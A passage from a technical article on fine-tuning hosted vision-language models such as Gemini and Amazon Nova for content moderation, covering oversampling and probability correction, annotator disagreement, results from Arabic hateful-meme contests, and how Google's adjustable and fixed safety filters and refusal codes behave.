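where $p$ is the probability that an item deserved and $q$ is the one that the model learns. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by nine gives 2.25, which is 69%. To recover the original probability, the operator divides the odds by $k$, or equivalently calculates

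$$p = \frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

The previous calculation assumes that violations are as common in live traffic as they were in the team's data before oversampling. Suppose they made up 10% of that data but make up 2.7% of live posts, as in the random Bluesky sample. The training file had even odds of a violation, while the live odds are 0.027/0.973, or about 0.028. Multiplying the model's odds of 2.25 by 0.028 gives odds of roughly 0.062, so the ambiguous image has about a 6% chance of being a violation. This calculation replaces the previous one and holds only if live violations and harmless posts resemble those in the training data. Models are also often overconfident, so a team should check the corrected probabilities against new labels.

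If the service returns only a word, there are no probabilities to correct. With randomness turned off, a model choosing between two one-token labels answers "violation" when $q$ is above 50%, so the number of copies sets the threshold for $p$. Nine copies put that threshold at 10%, which raises recall and lowers precision. This suits an operator who thinks missing a violation is nine times as bad as removing a harmless post, because the expected harm of the two choices is equal at 10%. If missing a violation is only three times as bad, three copies would be the better choice, since they put the threshold at 25%. There is no special reason to aim for a 50% share when the service returns only a word.

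The team could instead delete eight out of nine harmless images, which also makes the classes equal and shifts the odds by the same factor. Training on 200 images is much cheaper than training on 1,800, but the model sees far fewer kinds of harmless post and could raise more false alarms.

The team must split its data into training, validation and test sets before duplicating any violations. Suppose it first duplicates each violating image so that the file contains nine copies, then puts a random 20% of the file into the test set. For any violating image in the test set, the chance that none of the other eight copies landed in the training set is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. The model has therefore been trained on practically every violation in the test set but on none of the harmless test images, so recall mostly measures how well it memorized the training data. Precision also looks better,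 because the duplication has raised the share of violations in the test set to half.

The same mistake makes the validation file unreliable for choosing a checkpoint. Reposts, memes made from the same template and pieces of the same video cause a milder version of the problem, so related items should all go into the same set.

### Whose labels

Oversampling also multiplies labelling mistakes. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of each class. Out of 100 violations and 900 harmless images, they label 95 violations correctly and mislabel 45 harmless images as violations. About a third of the images labelled as violations are then mistakes, and the training file repeats each of them nine times.

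Annotators can disagree far more than that. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had 19,422 YouTube videos labeled by ten trained communication students (whom they call domain experts), GPT-4-Turbo and crowdworkers. The experts labeled 78% of the videos harmful, the crowdworkers 65% and GPT-4-Turbo 54%. All three agreed that 5,109 videos were harmful and 589 were harmless, so they were unanimous on only 29% of the videos. A model that perfectly learned one set of labels would therefore get a mediocre score when tested against another.

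Three crowdworkers labelled each video, and they barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their majority votes also predicted the experts' labels only slightly better than chance. Jo and Wojcieszak report an area under the ROC curve of 0.52 for the crowdworkers and 0.70 for GPT-4-Turbo, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match.

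Three runs of GPT-4-Turbo agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.78, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. It also received only 14 still frames, a thumbnail and text, while the people could watch the videos.

MetaHarm defines harm unusually broadly, including video game play and clickbait titles, but a narrower policy would not necessarily make moderators agree more. The experts' agreement was highest (87%) for "addictive" content, the category that includes gameplay, and lowest (59%) for hate and harassment, which is central to most moderation policies. A platform should have several moderators label some of the same posts to find out how much of the model's apparent error is disagreement among its own staff.

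The dataset also has gaps that a platform's own archive might share. YouTube had already removed some videos before Jo and Wojcieszak could collect them, so the clearest violations are probably underrepresented. The harmless videos came from searches, channels and datasets chosen to find harmful ones, so the training data would include plenty of borderline material and very little of the ordinary video that makes up most of a platform's traffic.

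### One-word answers and written reasons

The correct output in a training example can be just the label or an explanation followed by the label. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation*, compared the two approaches on Chinese text. They fine-tuned two open-weight Baichuan2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on up to 7,200 posts divided equally among five kinds of harm and a harmless class. GPT-4 wrote the explanations without first being given the human label, because it might otherwise have produced a justification for whatever the label was.

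Training on labels alone led to severe overfitting. When Ma and colleagues tested the label-only 13B model on hate speech datasets from other platforms and in another language, it put every post in the same category. The models trained with explanations reached F1 scores above 80% on those datasets. This is a strong reason to include explanations if a platform expects its content to change, but the test was harsh and the models were older and text-only.

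The explanations seem to be useful mainly during training. When Ma and colleagues told the 7B model to give only the label, its average F1 on the Chinese test posts fell slightly, from 76.3% to 74.4%, while the 13B model's rose from 76.2% to 76.8%. A platform might get most of the benefit without paying for long answers. Liu and colleagues found little spread in the probabilities after written reasoning. Short answers might keep them more spread out, which would leave the operator a usable threshold. Nobody seems to have tested training a hosted vision-language model on explanations and then asking it for only the label.

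Among the hosted services, Amazon's Nova 2 has a dedicated field for reasoning in its training examples. AWS counts the reasoning tokens in the loss along with the answer. If the reasoning has 99 tokens and the label has one, the label contributes only one of the 100 terms in the loss, and the model is trained mostly to imitate the explanation. A poor explanation could do a lot of damage. AWS suggests using a stronger model to write the reasoning if the dataset has none, and advises turning reasoning off in both training and use when the examples contain only answers. On Google's service, a team could put a short explanation in the answer text. The explanation would have to come before the label to influence it, because the model writes from left to right.

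### Cleaning the data

Ma and colleagues also measured how wrong labels affected F1. GPT-4 gave a label with each explanation, and they first trained the 7B model on those labels even when a human annotator had disagreed. The model reached an average F1 of 71.5%, close to GPT-4's 72.3%. Discarding the examples that GPT-4 had got wrong raised the F1 to 76.3%. Asking GPT-4 to retry those examples and discarding only the ones it still got wrong raised it to 76.8%.

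This is a reason to remove wrong labels, not hard posts, because the discarded examples were mislabelled as well as difficult. If a model's output differs from a moderator's correct label on a difficult post, the reason may simply be that the platform's policy is unusual. A tuned model probably has the most to learn from such posts, so a person should review them before a script deletes them.

A person can't check every example in a large dataset. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-billion-parameter moderation model that the company Hello Group trained itself, using open-weight components. In one case the team cut 840,000 examples to a core set of about 70,000. Two larger open-weight models checked the examples, and the team also rescored them by loss. A high loss can indicate a wrong label or a hard example.

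Zhang and colleagues then tested a version of the model trained without this curation on images in which spammers had hidden or distorted forbidden text. The share of forbidden characters the model recognised fell from 82.8% to 79.4%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.08% to 0.31%. For every million harmless images, that would mean 3,100 false alarms instead of 800. The uncurated version also lacked some data augmentation (altered copies of training images), so the lack of curation may not account for the whole difference. The recognition percentages measure only how well the model reads text, which is one part of moderation.

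### How many examples

Google suggests starting with 100 examples and scaling up to thousands if needed. AWS recommends at least 200 per task and says that a few hundred consistent examples typically outperform thousands of noisy ones. Neither guide supports its advice with accuracy figures for different dataset sizes, and none of the experiments described so far varied only the dataset size for a hosted moderation model.

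The open-weight results do at least support the preference for quality. When Ma and colleagues discarded GPT-4's mistakes from the training data, F1 rose by almost five points, even though the model trained on fewer examples. GPT-4 found about 78% of the correct labels on the test posts. If it did equally well on the training posts, discarding its mistakes cut the dataset from 7,200 examples to around 5,600.

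Much larger datasets can help too. Xuanwu's average recall on moderation tasks rose from 57% to 94% in a training stage with 2.8 million examples, of which 646,000 concerned moderation. But that stage updated the whole model and added general and anti-spam data, so the result doesn't show how much the first 1,000 moderation examples helped.

The number of examples of each violation also matters more than the total. In a dataset of 500 posts with 10% violations, nine harm labels would average five or six examples each. Applying AWS's figure of 200 to every label would require 1,800 violations. At the 2.7% rate of the random Bluesky posts, a team would have to label about 67,000 random posts to get that many. The team would instead take most of its violations from user reports and past removals, which makes the odds correction necessary and may leave out the kinds of violation that users rarely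 report.

A team can measure the value of more data by training on nested sets of, for example, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples and scoring every model on the same test set. It should fix the number of epochs, because Google's default changes with the size of the dataset. If macro F1 rises from 1,000 to 2,000 examples by more than it varies between repeated runs, labelling more data is probably worth the money. If it has levelled off, the money may be better spent on a second opinion on the existing labels.

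## How much fine-tuning has improved moderation accuracy

Very few published studies have measured a hosted vision-language model before and after fine-tuning on a moderation task. The most direct test is in *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes*, where AlDahoul and Zaki (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise hateful Arabic memes. They report a macro F1 of 61.09% for the base model and 76.49% for the tuned one, which then won a contest. Training was not the only difference between the two runs, so it may not account for the whole 15-point gain.

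### The Arabic meme study

MAHED 2025 was a contest on detecting hope and hate in Arabic posts. In its meme task, systems received an image and the Arabic text in it, and had to decide whether the meme was hateful. AlDahoul and Zaki trained on 2,143 memes and compared their systems on 606 others.

The tuned model's prompt was very short. It described Gemini as an analyst of hate speech in Arabic memes and asked for "hate" or "no_hate". The training data included each hateful meme nine times, and training ran for three epochs with a learning rate multiplier of 0.5 and an adapter size of 2. Thinking and the adjustable safety filters were turned off. The learning rate and adapter size were cautious choices, at half of Google's recommended rate and a quarter of the default size for Flash models. The paper reports no runs with other settings, so the defaults might have done better or worse.

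The rivals included two tuned open-weight models. One was Llama 3.2 11B. The other was PaliGemma 2, in which they trained only the part that connects the image encoder to the language model. They also prompted GPT-4o-mini, without tuning it, in three ways:

- The broad prompt asked it to flag anything derogatory or likely to create a hostile environment, even in jest.
- The balanced prompt defined hate but exempted political criticism and harmless satire.
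- The short prompt was the one they used for tuned Gemini.

A cheaper approach used one of Google's embedding models, which turns an image or a text into a list of 512 numbers. The researchers kept the embedding model fixed and trained only a small classifier on the numbers, either a support vector machine (which looks for a boundary between the two classes) or a small neural network. They also tried two ready-made safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation tool.

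The counts in the table are derived from the published percentages. With 154 hateful and 452 harmless memes, whole-number counts reproduce the accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of every system listed.

| System | Hateful memes caught (of 154) | Harmless memes flagged (of 452) | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tuned | 89 | 36 | 83.33% | 76.49% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, tuned | 90 | 55 | 80.36% | 73.58% |
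| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 66 | 18 | 82.51% | 72.29% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced prompt | 85 | 57 | 79.21% | 71.84% |
| GPT-4o-mini, broad prompt | 122 | 121 | 74.75% | 71.34% |
| Embeddings with support vector machine | 88 | 70 | 77.56% | 70.65% |
| Embeddings with neural network | 84 | 66 | 77.56% | 70.14% |
| PaliGemma 2, tuned | 75 | 62 | 76.73% | 68.12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77 | 96 | 71.45% | 63.77% |
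| Gemini 2.5 Flash, base, broad prompt | 109 | 172 | 64.19% | 61.09% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 19 | 30 | 72.77% | 51.18% |

A classifier that never flagged anything would get 74.59% accuracy here and a macro F1 of about 43%. Base Gemini, Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool all have lower accuracy than that. OpenAI's tool was at a particular disadvantage because its hate categories work only on text.

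AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that tuned Gemini was best on every measure and that tuned Llama consistently came second. Both claims hold in their main results table, but that table includes GPT-4o-mini only with the balanced prompt. In a separate table covering the other two prompts, GPT-4o-mini with the short prompt had higher macro precision than tuned Gemini (80.86% against 78.84%) and higher accuracy than tuned Llama. With the broad prompt, it had higher macro recall than tuned Gemini (76.23% against 74.91%). Tuned Gemini still led on accuracy, macro F1 and macro F2.

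Even after fine-tuning, PaliGemma 2 performed worse than GPT-4o-mini did with any of the three prompts, and worse than the embeddings with a simple classifier. This could be because the model is small (3 billion parameters), because so little of it was trainable, or both.

### What changed between base and tuned Gemini

The tuned Gemini model caught fewer hateful memes than the base model, 89 instead of 109. Its whole advantage came from harmless memes, where false alarms fell from 172 to 36. As a result, the share of flagged memes that were actually hateful rose from 39% to 71%. This is a large improvement for a platform that removes posts automatically, but perhaps not for one where people review every flag and the main concern is missing hateful content. On the hateful class alone, F2, which favours recall, was 60.8% for the base model and 60.1% for the tuned one.

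The difference in prompts could explain part of this. The researchers gave base Gemini the broad prompt, which is likely to produce false alarms, and tuned Gemini the short one. They don't report a score for base Gemini with the short prompt. They also state the thinking and safety settings only for the tuned model, so those may have differed too.

Switching GPT-4o-mini from the broad prompt to the short one, without any training, cut its false alarms on these memes from 121 to 18. It also cut the number of hateful memes caught from 122 to 66, so macro F1 rose by less than a point even though accuracy rose by almost eight. If base Gemini had reacted the same way, the short prompt would have closed much of the accuracy gap and left most of the macro F1 gap. But base Gemini had much more room to improve. If the short prompt had raised its macro F1 to GPT-4o-mini's level of about 72%, training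 would account for only about four points of the gap.

There is a way to check whether tuned Gemini was actually better at telling hateful memes from harmless ones, or just stood at a convenient point between caution and zeal. Suppose an operator sent 41% of the memes to GPT-4o-mini with the broad prompt and the rest with the short one, choosing at random. The expected number of hateful memes caught would be

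$$0.41 \times 122 + 0.59 \times 66 \approx 89$$

which is exactly what tuned Gemini caught. The expected number of false alarms would be

$$0.41 \times 121 + 0.59 \times 18 \approx 60$$

Tuned Gemini raised 36 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini could not match its performance by switching between those two prompts. The support vector machine did not match it either, catching 88 hateful memes but raising 70 false alarms. These comparisons are better evidence for the tuned model than the 15-point rise, although they are with other systems and not with Gemini before tuning.

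With the support vector machine, image embeddings of the memes alone reached a macro F1 of 70.34%, and embeddings of the extracted text alone reached 57.33%. Averaging the two gave 70.65%, practically no better than the image embeddings alone. AlDahoul and Zaki suggest that the embedding model already captures the text in the image.

### How much could be chance

With the short prompt, untuned GPT-4o-mini labelled 500 of the 606 memes correctly, and tuned Gemini labelled 505. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items is

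$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8333 \times 0.1667}{606}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, which is about nine memes. A difference of five is therefore nothing to get excited about.

This formula applies to a single model. Comparing two models on the same memes can be more precise, because only the memes that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. There were at least 41 of these, since tuned Gemini caught 23 more hateful memes and wrongly flagged 18 more harmless ones. If the two models were equally accurate, chance would typically produce a gap of at least $\sqrt{41}$, or about 6.4 memes. The actual gap of five memes is smaller than that, however much the two models' errors overlapped.

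Macro F1 separates the two models more clearly, at 76.49% and 72.29%. The standard error of this 4.2-point gap is roughly 1.6 points if the models made mostly the same mistakes and 3.1 if their mistakes were unrelated. The gap is therefore between 1.4 and 2.5 standard errors, and the usual threshold for significance is two. Publishing each model's answer for every meme would show whether the gap passes that threshold. The gap between base and tuned Gemini is more than five standard errors even on the less favourable assumption, so those two setups certainly performed differently, but the cause of the difference is uncertain.

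None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. AlDahoul and Zaki report only one result for tuned Gemini on each test set. Khelili and Abdeli (2026), in *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, trained their own Arabic meme classifier twice with identical settings and got macro F1 scores of 75.56% and 75.97% on 500 memes. Those scores are close, but they come from only two runs of a much smaller system.

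### Uncertain splits and machine-made labels

AlDahoul and Zaki give a total of 4,500 memes, but the splits they list (2,143 for training, 312 for validation and 606 for testing) sum to 3,061. The published version, *NYUAD at MAHED Shared Task* (2025), repeats these figures. The contest's organisers, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2025), give a total of 3,562 in *MAHED Shared Task*, including the final test set of 500. Adding 500 to 3,061 gives 3,561, so the 4,500 is probably a mistake and the splits are probably right to within one meme.

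A more serious problem is that both versions describe the 606 memes as test data in some places and validation data in others. If the researchers used these memes to choose prompts, settings or checkpoints, the scores in the table are somewhat too high, possibly by different amounts for different systems. They did tune the support vector machine for the highest F1 and F2, but do not say which memes they used.

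According to Zaghouani and colleagues, several large language models labelled the training and development memes, imitating human annotators. People labelled the set that the organisers call "dev-test", which is probably the 606, based on the sums above. If so, Gemini was fine-tuned on labels from other models but tested against labels from people.

This might explain why the tuned model missed 42% of the hateful memes. Ninefold oversampling should make a model flag memes more readily. But if nine copies were enough to balance the classes, only about one training meme in ten was labeled hateful, compared with one in four of the 606. The models that labeled the training data may have applied a narrower definition of hate than the human labelers did. If so, a platform that trains on its own moderators' decisions could gain more than this study suggests, though nobody has tested that on these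 memes.

### The contest result

The doubt about validation data does not apply to the 500 memes in the contest's final test, because the organisers built that set separately for the contest. Tuned Gemini scored a macro F1 of 79.6% on it and finished first of seven entries. The next three scored 75.0%, 74.4% and 71.8%, and the organisers' baseline scored 70%. The second-place system, described in *YassirEA at MAHED 2025* (El Attar, 2025), combined an image encoder with an Arabic text encoder. The third-place system, described in *AraMinds at MAHED 2025* (Zaytoon, Salem and colleagues, 2025), used vision-language models trained on several objectives at once.

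The score of 79.6% is higher than the 76.49% from the 606 memes, but accuracy fell from 83.3% to 80.0%. The published scores imply that about 200 of the 500 memes were hateful, and that the model caught about 165 of them and wrongly flagged about 65 of the 300 harmless ones.

| | 606 memes | 500 contest memes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of memes that were hateful | 25% | 40% |
| Share of hateful memes caught | 58% | 82% |
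| Share of harmless memes flagged | 8% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Macro F1 | 76.5% | 79.6% |

At the contest's error rates, a test set with only 25% hateful memes would have given a macro F1 of about 76%, almost the same as before. So the higher score mostly reflects a more balanced test set.

The change in behaviour is harder to explain. The model caught far more of the hateful memes than on the first set, but it also flagged harmless ones nearly three times as often. The new set may have contained different kinds of memes, or the annotators may have used a different standard for what counts as hateful. A platform that chose this model for its 8% false alarm rate would have had many more false alarms than it expected.

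Tuned Gemini's first place in the contest is still the study's best evidence that a tuned hosted model can compete with systems built specially for the task. Its 4.6-point lead over the runner-up has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points, so the lead is probably real but not certain. The result doesn't show how much the tuning contributed, because the researchers report no score for base Gemini on the 500 memes.

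### Other tests of tuned hosted models

The same team also tuned hosted models on Arabic text, where their advantage over a cheap classifier nearly disappeared. In one task, which sorted 1,477 test posts into hope, hate or neither, tuned GPT-4o-mini scored a macro F1 of 69.7%, tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, and a support vector machine using fixed Google text embeddings scored 68.9%. Combining all three by majority vote, and adding another GPT-4o-mini tuned to separate hope posts from those that were neither, scored 72.1%. This placed second, behind an ensemble of Arabic language models at 72.3%.

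In the other text task, three fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini labelled emotion, offensiveness and hate. They placed first with an average macro F1 of 57.8%, ahead of 55.3% for the runner-up. AlDahoul and Zaki report no scores for the untuned model on either task, so neither result measures the gain from fine-tuning.

The providers have not reported how much fine-tuning improves moderation of content that includes images. When OpenAI launched image fine-tuning in 2024, none of its examples involved moderation, and Amazon used only text when it fine-tuned Nova Lite for moderation.

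No published study seems to have measured how fine-tuning a hosted model affects video moderation. EXIST, a yearly contest on detecting sexism in social media, would be a good place to test this because it includes TikTok videos as well as memes. Two entries instead used hosted models to describe content for a separate classifier. Arcos, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, first gave a classifier each meme's text and an automatic caption, for a macro F1 of 72.98%. Adding a description written by GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned, raised it to 81.14%. For the videos, *Tackling Sexism in Multimodal Social Media* (Ali, Yendapalli and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini to write summaries and analyses.

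### Evidence from 2026

Newer Arabic data gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison, but for an open-weight model. For *AHA-Memes*, by Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), trained native speakers labeled 5,000 memes. They agreed very closely on which memes were hateful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 out of 1. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, on 3,500 of the memes and tested it on 1,000. Its macro F1 rose from 64.3% to 76.8%.

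In this study, tuning corrected under-flagging, the opposite of the problem in the earlier study. The published figures imply that the untuned model caught 107 of 337 hateful memes and wrongly flagged 27 harmless ones, while the tuned model caught 221 and wrongly flagged 87. The share of all memes flagged rose from 13% to 31%, close to the 34% that were hateful. In the earlier study, tuning reduced the share that Gemini flagged from 46% to 21%, when 25% were hateful. Much of what both models learned seems to be how often the annotators labeled memes hateful.

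Putting labelled examples in the prompt can provide part of the gain from tuning without any training. When Kmainasi and colleagues gave untuned Qwen3-VL-8B five similar, labelled memes in the prompt, it reached 70.8%, which was about half of the improvement achieved by tuning. Results on English memes also suggest that prompting helps. *PEST* (2026) reports macro F1 scores of 80.25% and 89.07% for untuned GPT-4o on two English datasets, with worked examples in the prompt. A fair test of a tuned hosted model would compare it with its base model given similar examples, and attribute only the remaining improvement to training.

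Kmainasi and colleagues also tested hosted models without fine-tuning them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.1% and GPT-5 scored 62.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 49.9% and caught about one hateful meme in ten, though their list of models has Gemini 2.5 Flash in its place, so it is unclear which version they ran. If it was 3.5 Flash, Google's customers can now fine-tune it, and tuning could improve it a lot because it flagged so few of the hateful memes. A tuned score on the same 1,000 memes would show how much fine-tuning helps, but they did not include one.

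The contest that followed MAHED included a meme task, which used the AHA-Memes data and drew 16 submissions. None of the meme systems described in *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) involved tuning a hosted model. The three best systems all relied on tuned versions of Qwen3-VL. The winner averaged 22 models, 18 of them based on Qwen3-VL, and reached a macro F1 of 82.3%, compared with 79.0% for second place and 67.8% for the baseline.

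The team that had won with tuned Gemini a year earlier switched to Gemma 3, a small open-weight model from Google. In *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations of the memes. They finished fifth with 77.1%. They cite their earlier success with Gemini but don't explain the switch. The two contests used different memes, so we can't tell from 77.1% and the earlier 79.6% which approach is better.

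## What safety settings control and what they leave on

When AlDahoul and Zaki turned off the safety filters for their tuned Gemini model, they removed only part of what can stop a hosted model from labelling a hateful meme. There are four layers of protection:

- Trained refusals are part of the model itself. The provider trains the model to decline some requests, and it declines in ordinary text.
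- Adjustable filters are separate classifiers that score content for certain harms. The customer's safety setting determines how high a score must be before they block something.
- Fixed filters are also separate from the model, but customers can't change them. They cover a few severe harms, such as child sexual abuse material.
- Account monitoring looks for signs of abuse across a customer's requests, and can end with the provider suspending the account.

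A safety setting changes only the adjustable filters. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filters are a barrier against harmful output but don't directly influence the model's behaviour, and the model gets no feedback when a filter blocks its response. Turning them off therefore won't make the model itself less likely to refuse a request. That is probably why AlDahoul and colleagues had to reword their question in the nudity tests, even though they had set the adjustable filters to block nothing.

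### A violent image on its way through Gemini

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a bloody street fight. The platform sends it to a tuned Gemini model on Google Cloud and instructs the model to answer "violent" or "acceptable".

A filter can block the request before the photograph reaches the model. The only specific reason Google Cloud lists for this is PROHIBITED_CONTENT, which usually means child sexual abuse material, so the photograph of the street fight should pass. The model then processes the image and generates an answer, which filters check before the platform receives it. The table combines the codes in Google's filter guide with Google's instructions for handling blocked responses.

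| What happened | What the platform's software receives |
|---|---|
| A filter blocked the prompt | A block reason, such as PROHIBITED_CONTENT, and no answer |
| The model refused | Text declining the task, normally with the finish reason STOP |
| An adjustable filter blocked the answer | An empty answer with the finish reason SAFETY |
| A fixed filter blocked the answer | An empty answer with the finish reason PROHIBITED_CONTENT or SPII (sensitive personal information) |
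| The model classified the image | "violent" or "acceptable", with the finish reason STOP |
| Monitoring flagged the request | The same response as without monitoring |

Software that checks only the finish reason will count a refusal as a success, because STOP means only that the model reached a natural end. To catch refusals, the team has to compare the text with its list of labels.

The Gemini Developer API, a separate Google service, reports blocks differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a block makes the whole request fail with an HTTP 400 error and a reason code. Because a 400 error usually means a badly formed request, a moderation team should record the reason code before its software retries or discards the item.

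Google's guides differ on whether the adjustable filters apply to the input photograph. *Safety (Responsible AI)*, which covers Google Cloud, describes them as available only for responses. This is consistent with Google Cloud's list of reasons for blocking a prompt, which has no code for these filters. But the Developer API guide and *Understand and configure safety settings*, which is for people building apps with Google's Firebase tools, both describe a filter that can block either the input or the response.

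Whether a filter checks the prompt or only the answer matters little for most uses, but it could determine how much the filters interfere with moderation. A filter that checks the prompt also scores the bloody photograph, while one that checks only the answer scores a single word, such as "violent", which is not harmful in itself. Training the model to explain its decisions, as Ma and colleagues did with text, might cause more blocks even when only the answer is checked, because the explanation describes the violence. The two Google services may also work differently. A team can test this by sending a few dozen of its worst images with the filters on and counting the codes returned.

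### Gemini's categories and thresholds

The adjustable filters cover four main categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The Developer API adds a category for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety filters. Firebase lists a category for content that might mislead voters, which is available only for some models and regions.

The safety settings have no separate category for violence. "Dangerous content" covers material that promotes or enables harmful acts, and a photograph of a street fight doesn't obviously do either. Google Cloud's sample list of harm types for moderators separates "Dangerous" from "Violent" and reserves the latter for depictions of violence or gore. A filter might still score the photograph as dangerous or as harassment, but a platform can't assume that the strictest setting would catch graphic violence,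 or that violence triggered a block.

For each category, the customer can choose one of five settings.

| Setting | Content it blocks | Returns safety ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Rated low, medium or high | Yes |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Rated medium or high | Yes |
| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Rated high | Yes |
| BLOCK_NONE | None | Yes |
| OFF | None | No |

BLOCK_NONE and OFF have the same effect on blocking, and papers could easily use the names interchangeably. The filter still scores the content and returns its ratings with BLOCK_NONE, but the customer gets no ratings with OFF. Neither setting affects trained refusals, fixed filters or monitoring.

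On Google Cloud, the safety ratings include scores from 0 to 1, while the Developer API has offered only levels such as "low" and "medium". The scores would be a poor substitute for a confidence measure when a moderation model returns only a one-word label. They are based on Google's categories instead of the platform's policy, and if the filter checks only the response, they mostly rate how harmful the label itself is, such as the word "violent".

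### Probability and severity

A rating can refer to the probability that content belongs to a harm category, or to how severe the harm would be if it did. Google's Firebase guide gives friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and a medical or historical discussion of violence as an example of low probability with high severity.

The Developer API blocks content based only on the probability that it is unsafe. Google illustrates the drawback with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though many people would consider the second more severe.

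Google Cloud's service, where customers tune Gemini, offers two methods. PROBABILITY works like the Developer API. Despite its name, SEVERITY, the default, uses both the probability and severity scores and blocks content if either reaches the threshold, so it is at least as strict as PROBABILITY at the same threshold. For example, if a model's description of a war photograph had a low probability of harm but a high severity, Google Cloud's default would block it at BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, while the Developer API would let it through.

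Even this default is uncertain. An older reference page, Google's *SafetySetting*, lists probability alone as the default, and the controls in the Google Cloud console (the website where customers manage the service) use only probability. A team that keeps any filters on should therefore specify the method in its requests, because the same test could otherwise give different results in the console and in code.

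### Defaults and permissions

The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models on Google Cloud, and for Gemini 2.5 and later models on the Developer API. All the models Google now lists for supervised fine-tuning are recent enough to have this default, so the adjustable filters should block nothing if a team leaves the setting unchanged.

Older models had different defaults. An earlier version of Google's Developer API guide listed BLOCK_NONE as the default for newer stable models and BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE for the rest, with an exception for election content. If a study of an early Gemini model doesn't mention its safety settings, the filters may well have been on.

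The newer default also makes it less likely that filters lowered base Gemini's score in the Arabic meme study. AlDahoul and Zaki don't report a safety setting for the base model, but if they left it on its default, the adjustable filters probably weren't blocking anything.

Writing OFF into every request still makes sense because one code example in Google Cloud's current filter guide labels BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default, contradicting the rest of the page. An explicit setting takes only a few lines and lets readers of a study see what the researchers used.

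Google describes no special approval for OFF, but BLOCK_NONE is a restricted setting that some customers can't use with generally available models. A customer may therefore be free to turn the filter off but need permission to run it without blocking. If a team wants ratings but has no access to BLOCK_NONE, the closest alternative is BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, though it would block the responses that the filter rates highest. The Developer API's current guide doesn't list BLOCK_NONE among its thresholds.

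Google ties each version of the adjustable filters to a model version and doesn't update the filters for models it has already released, which helps anyone repeating an experiment with the same model. Google makes no such promise about the fixed filters.

### The setting belongs to the request

On Google Cloud, the customer sends safety settings with each image to be classified, after the model has been tuned. AlDahoul and Zaki report the safety setting along with three training hyperparameters (the number of epochs, the learning rate multiplier and the adapter size), but it isn't one itself. The request that starts a tuning job has fields for those three but none for safety. Firebase lets a developer set safety settings once for a whole app, but that only saves the developer from repeating them.

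A team can therefore test one tuned model with the filters off and again at BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH without paying for a second training job. If outcomes for the same images differ by more than they do between repeated runs, the filters are responsible. A safety setting of OFF also gives no information about the training data, because any screening of uploaded images happens separately.

Google's tuning guide doesn't describe any difference in how the filters work for tuned models. Customers call a tuned model the same way they call base Gemini, so the same settings should apply. The filters are separate from the weights that training adjusts, so fine-tuning can't remove them.

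Trained refusals, by contrast, depend on the model's weights. Fine-tuning makes the correct label more probable, which leaves less probability for the first word of a refusal. A tuned model should therefore refuse less often than its base model on images like those in the training data, even with identical safety settings. The effect may be weaker for kinds of images missing from that data.

### Google's advice to moderators

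For content moderation, Google Cloud recommends turning off the safety filters, setting the temperature to 0 and requesting output in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. It treats fine-tuning as an optional last step. It gives no measurements of how much each choice helps.

At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Google Cloud warns that answers can still vary slightly, so a borderline post may occasionally get a different label when the team sends it again.

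JSON output makes refusals easier to spot, because an apology in prose doesn't fit the format. For a tuned model, however, the advice to use JSON is in tension with Google's own warning that forcing the output into a format can reduce quality. A sensible compromise is to write the training answers in JSON, so that the model learns the format from them, and not to enforce it.

Google's sample prompt for moderators lists child sexual abuse material among the harms Gemini should identify. Since a fixed filter blocks prompts containing such material, the platform will often get the PROHIBITED_CONTENT code instead of that label. The platform needs a separate procedure for these items and shouldn't treat the code as proof of such material, because Google says only that the code usually indicates it.

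If a user publishes someone's bank details to harass them and the model quotes those details in its explanation, the fixed filter for personal information may block the whole answer, including the label. Having the model return only the label avoids this problem.

### Amazon's output model

Amazon applies its main controls in two places. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes a core model, which AWS trains to follow its rules, and a separate output model, which checks the core model's responses. The rules fall under four headings that AWS calls pillars:

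- safety, which covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances
- sensitive content, which includes profanity, nudity and bullying
- fairness, which covers bias and culture
- security, which covers malware and malicious content

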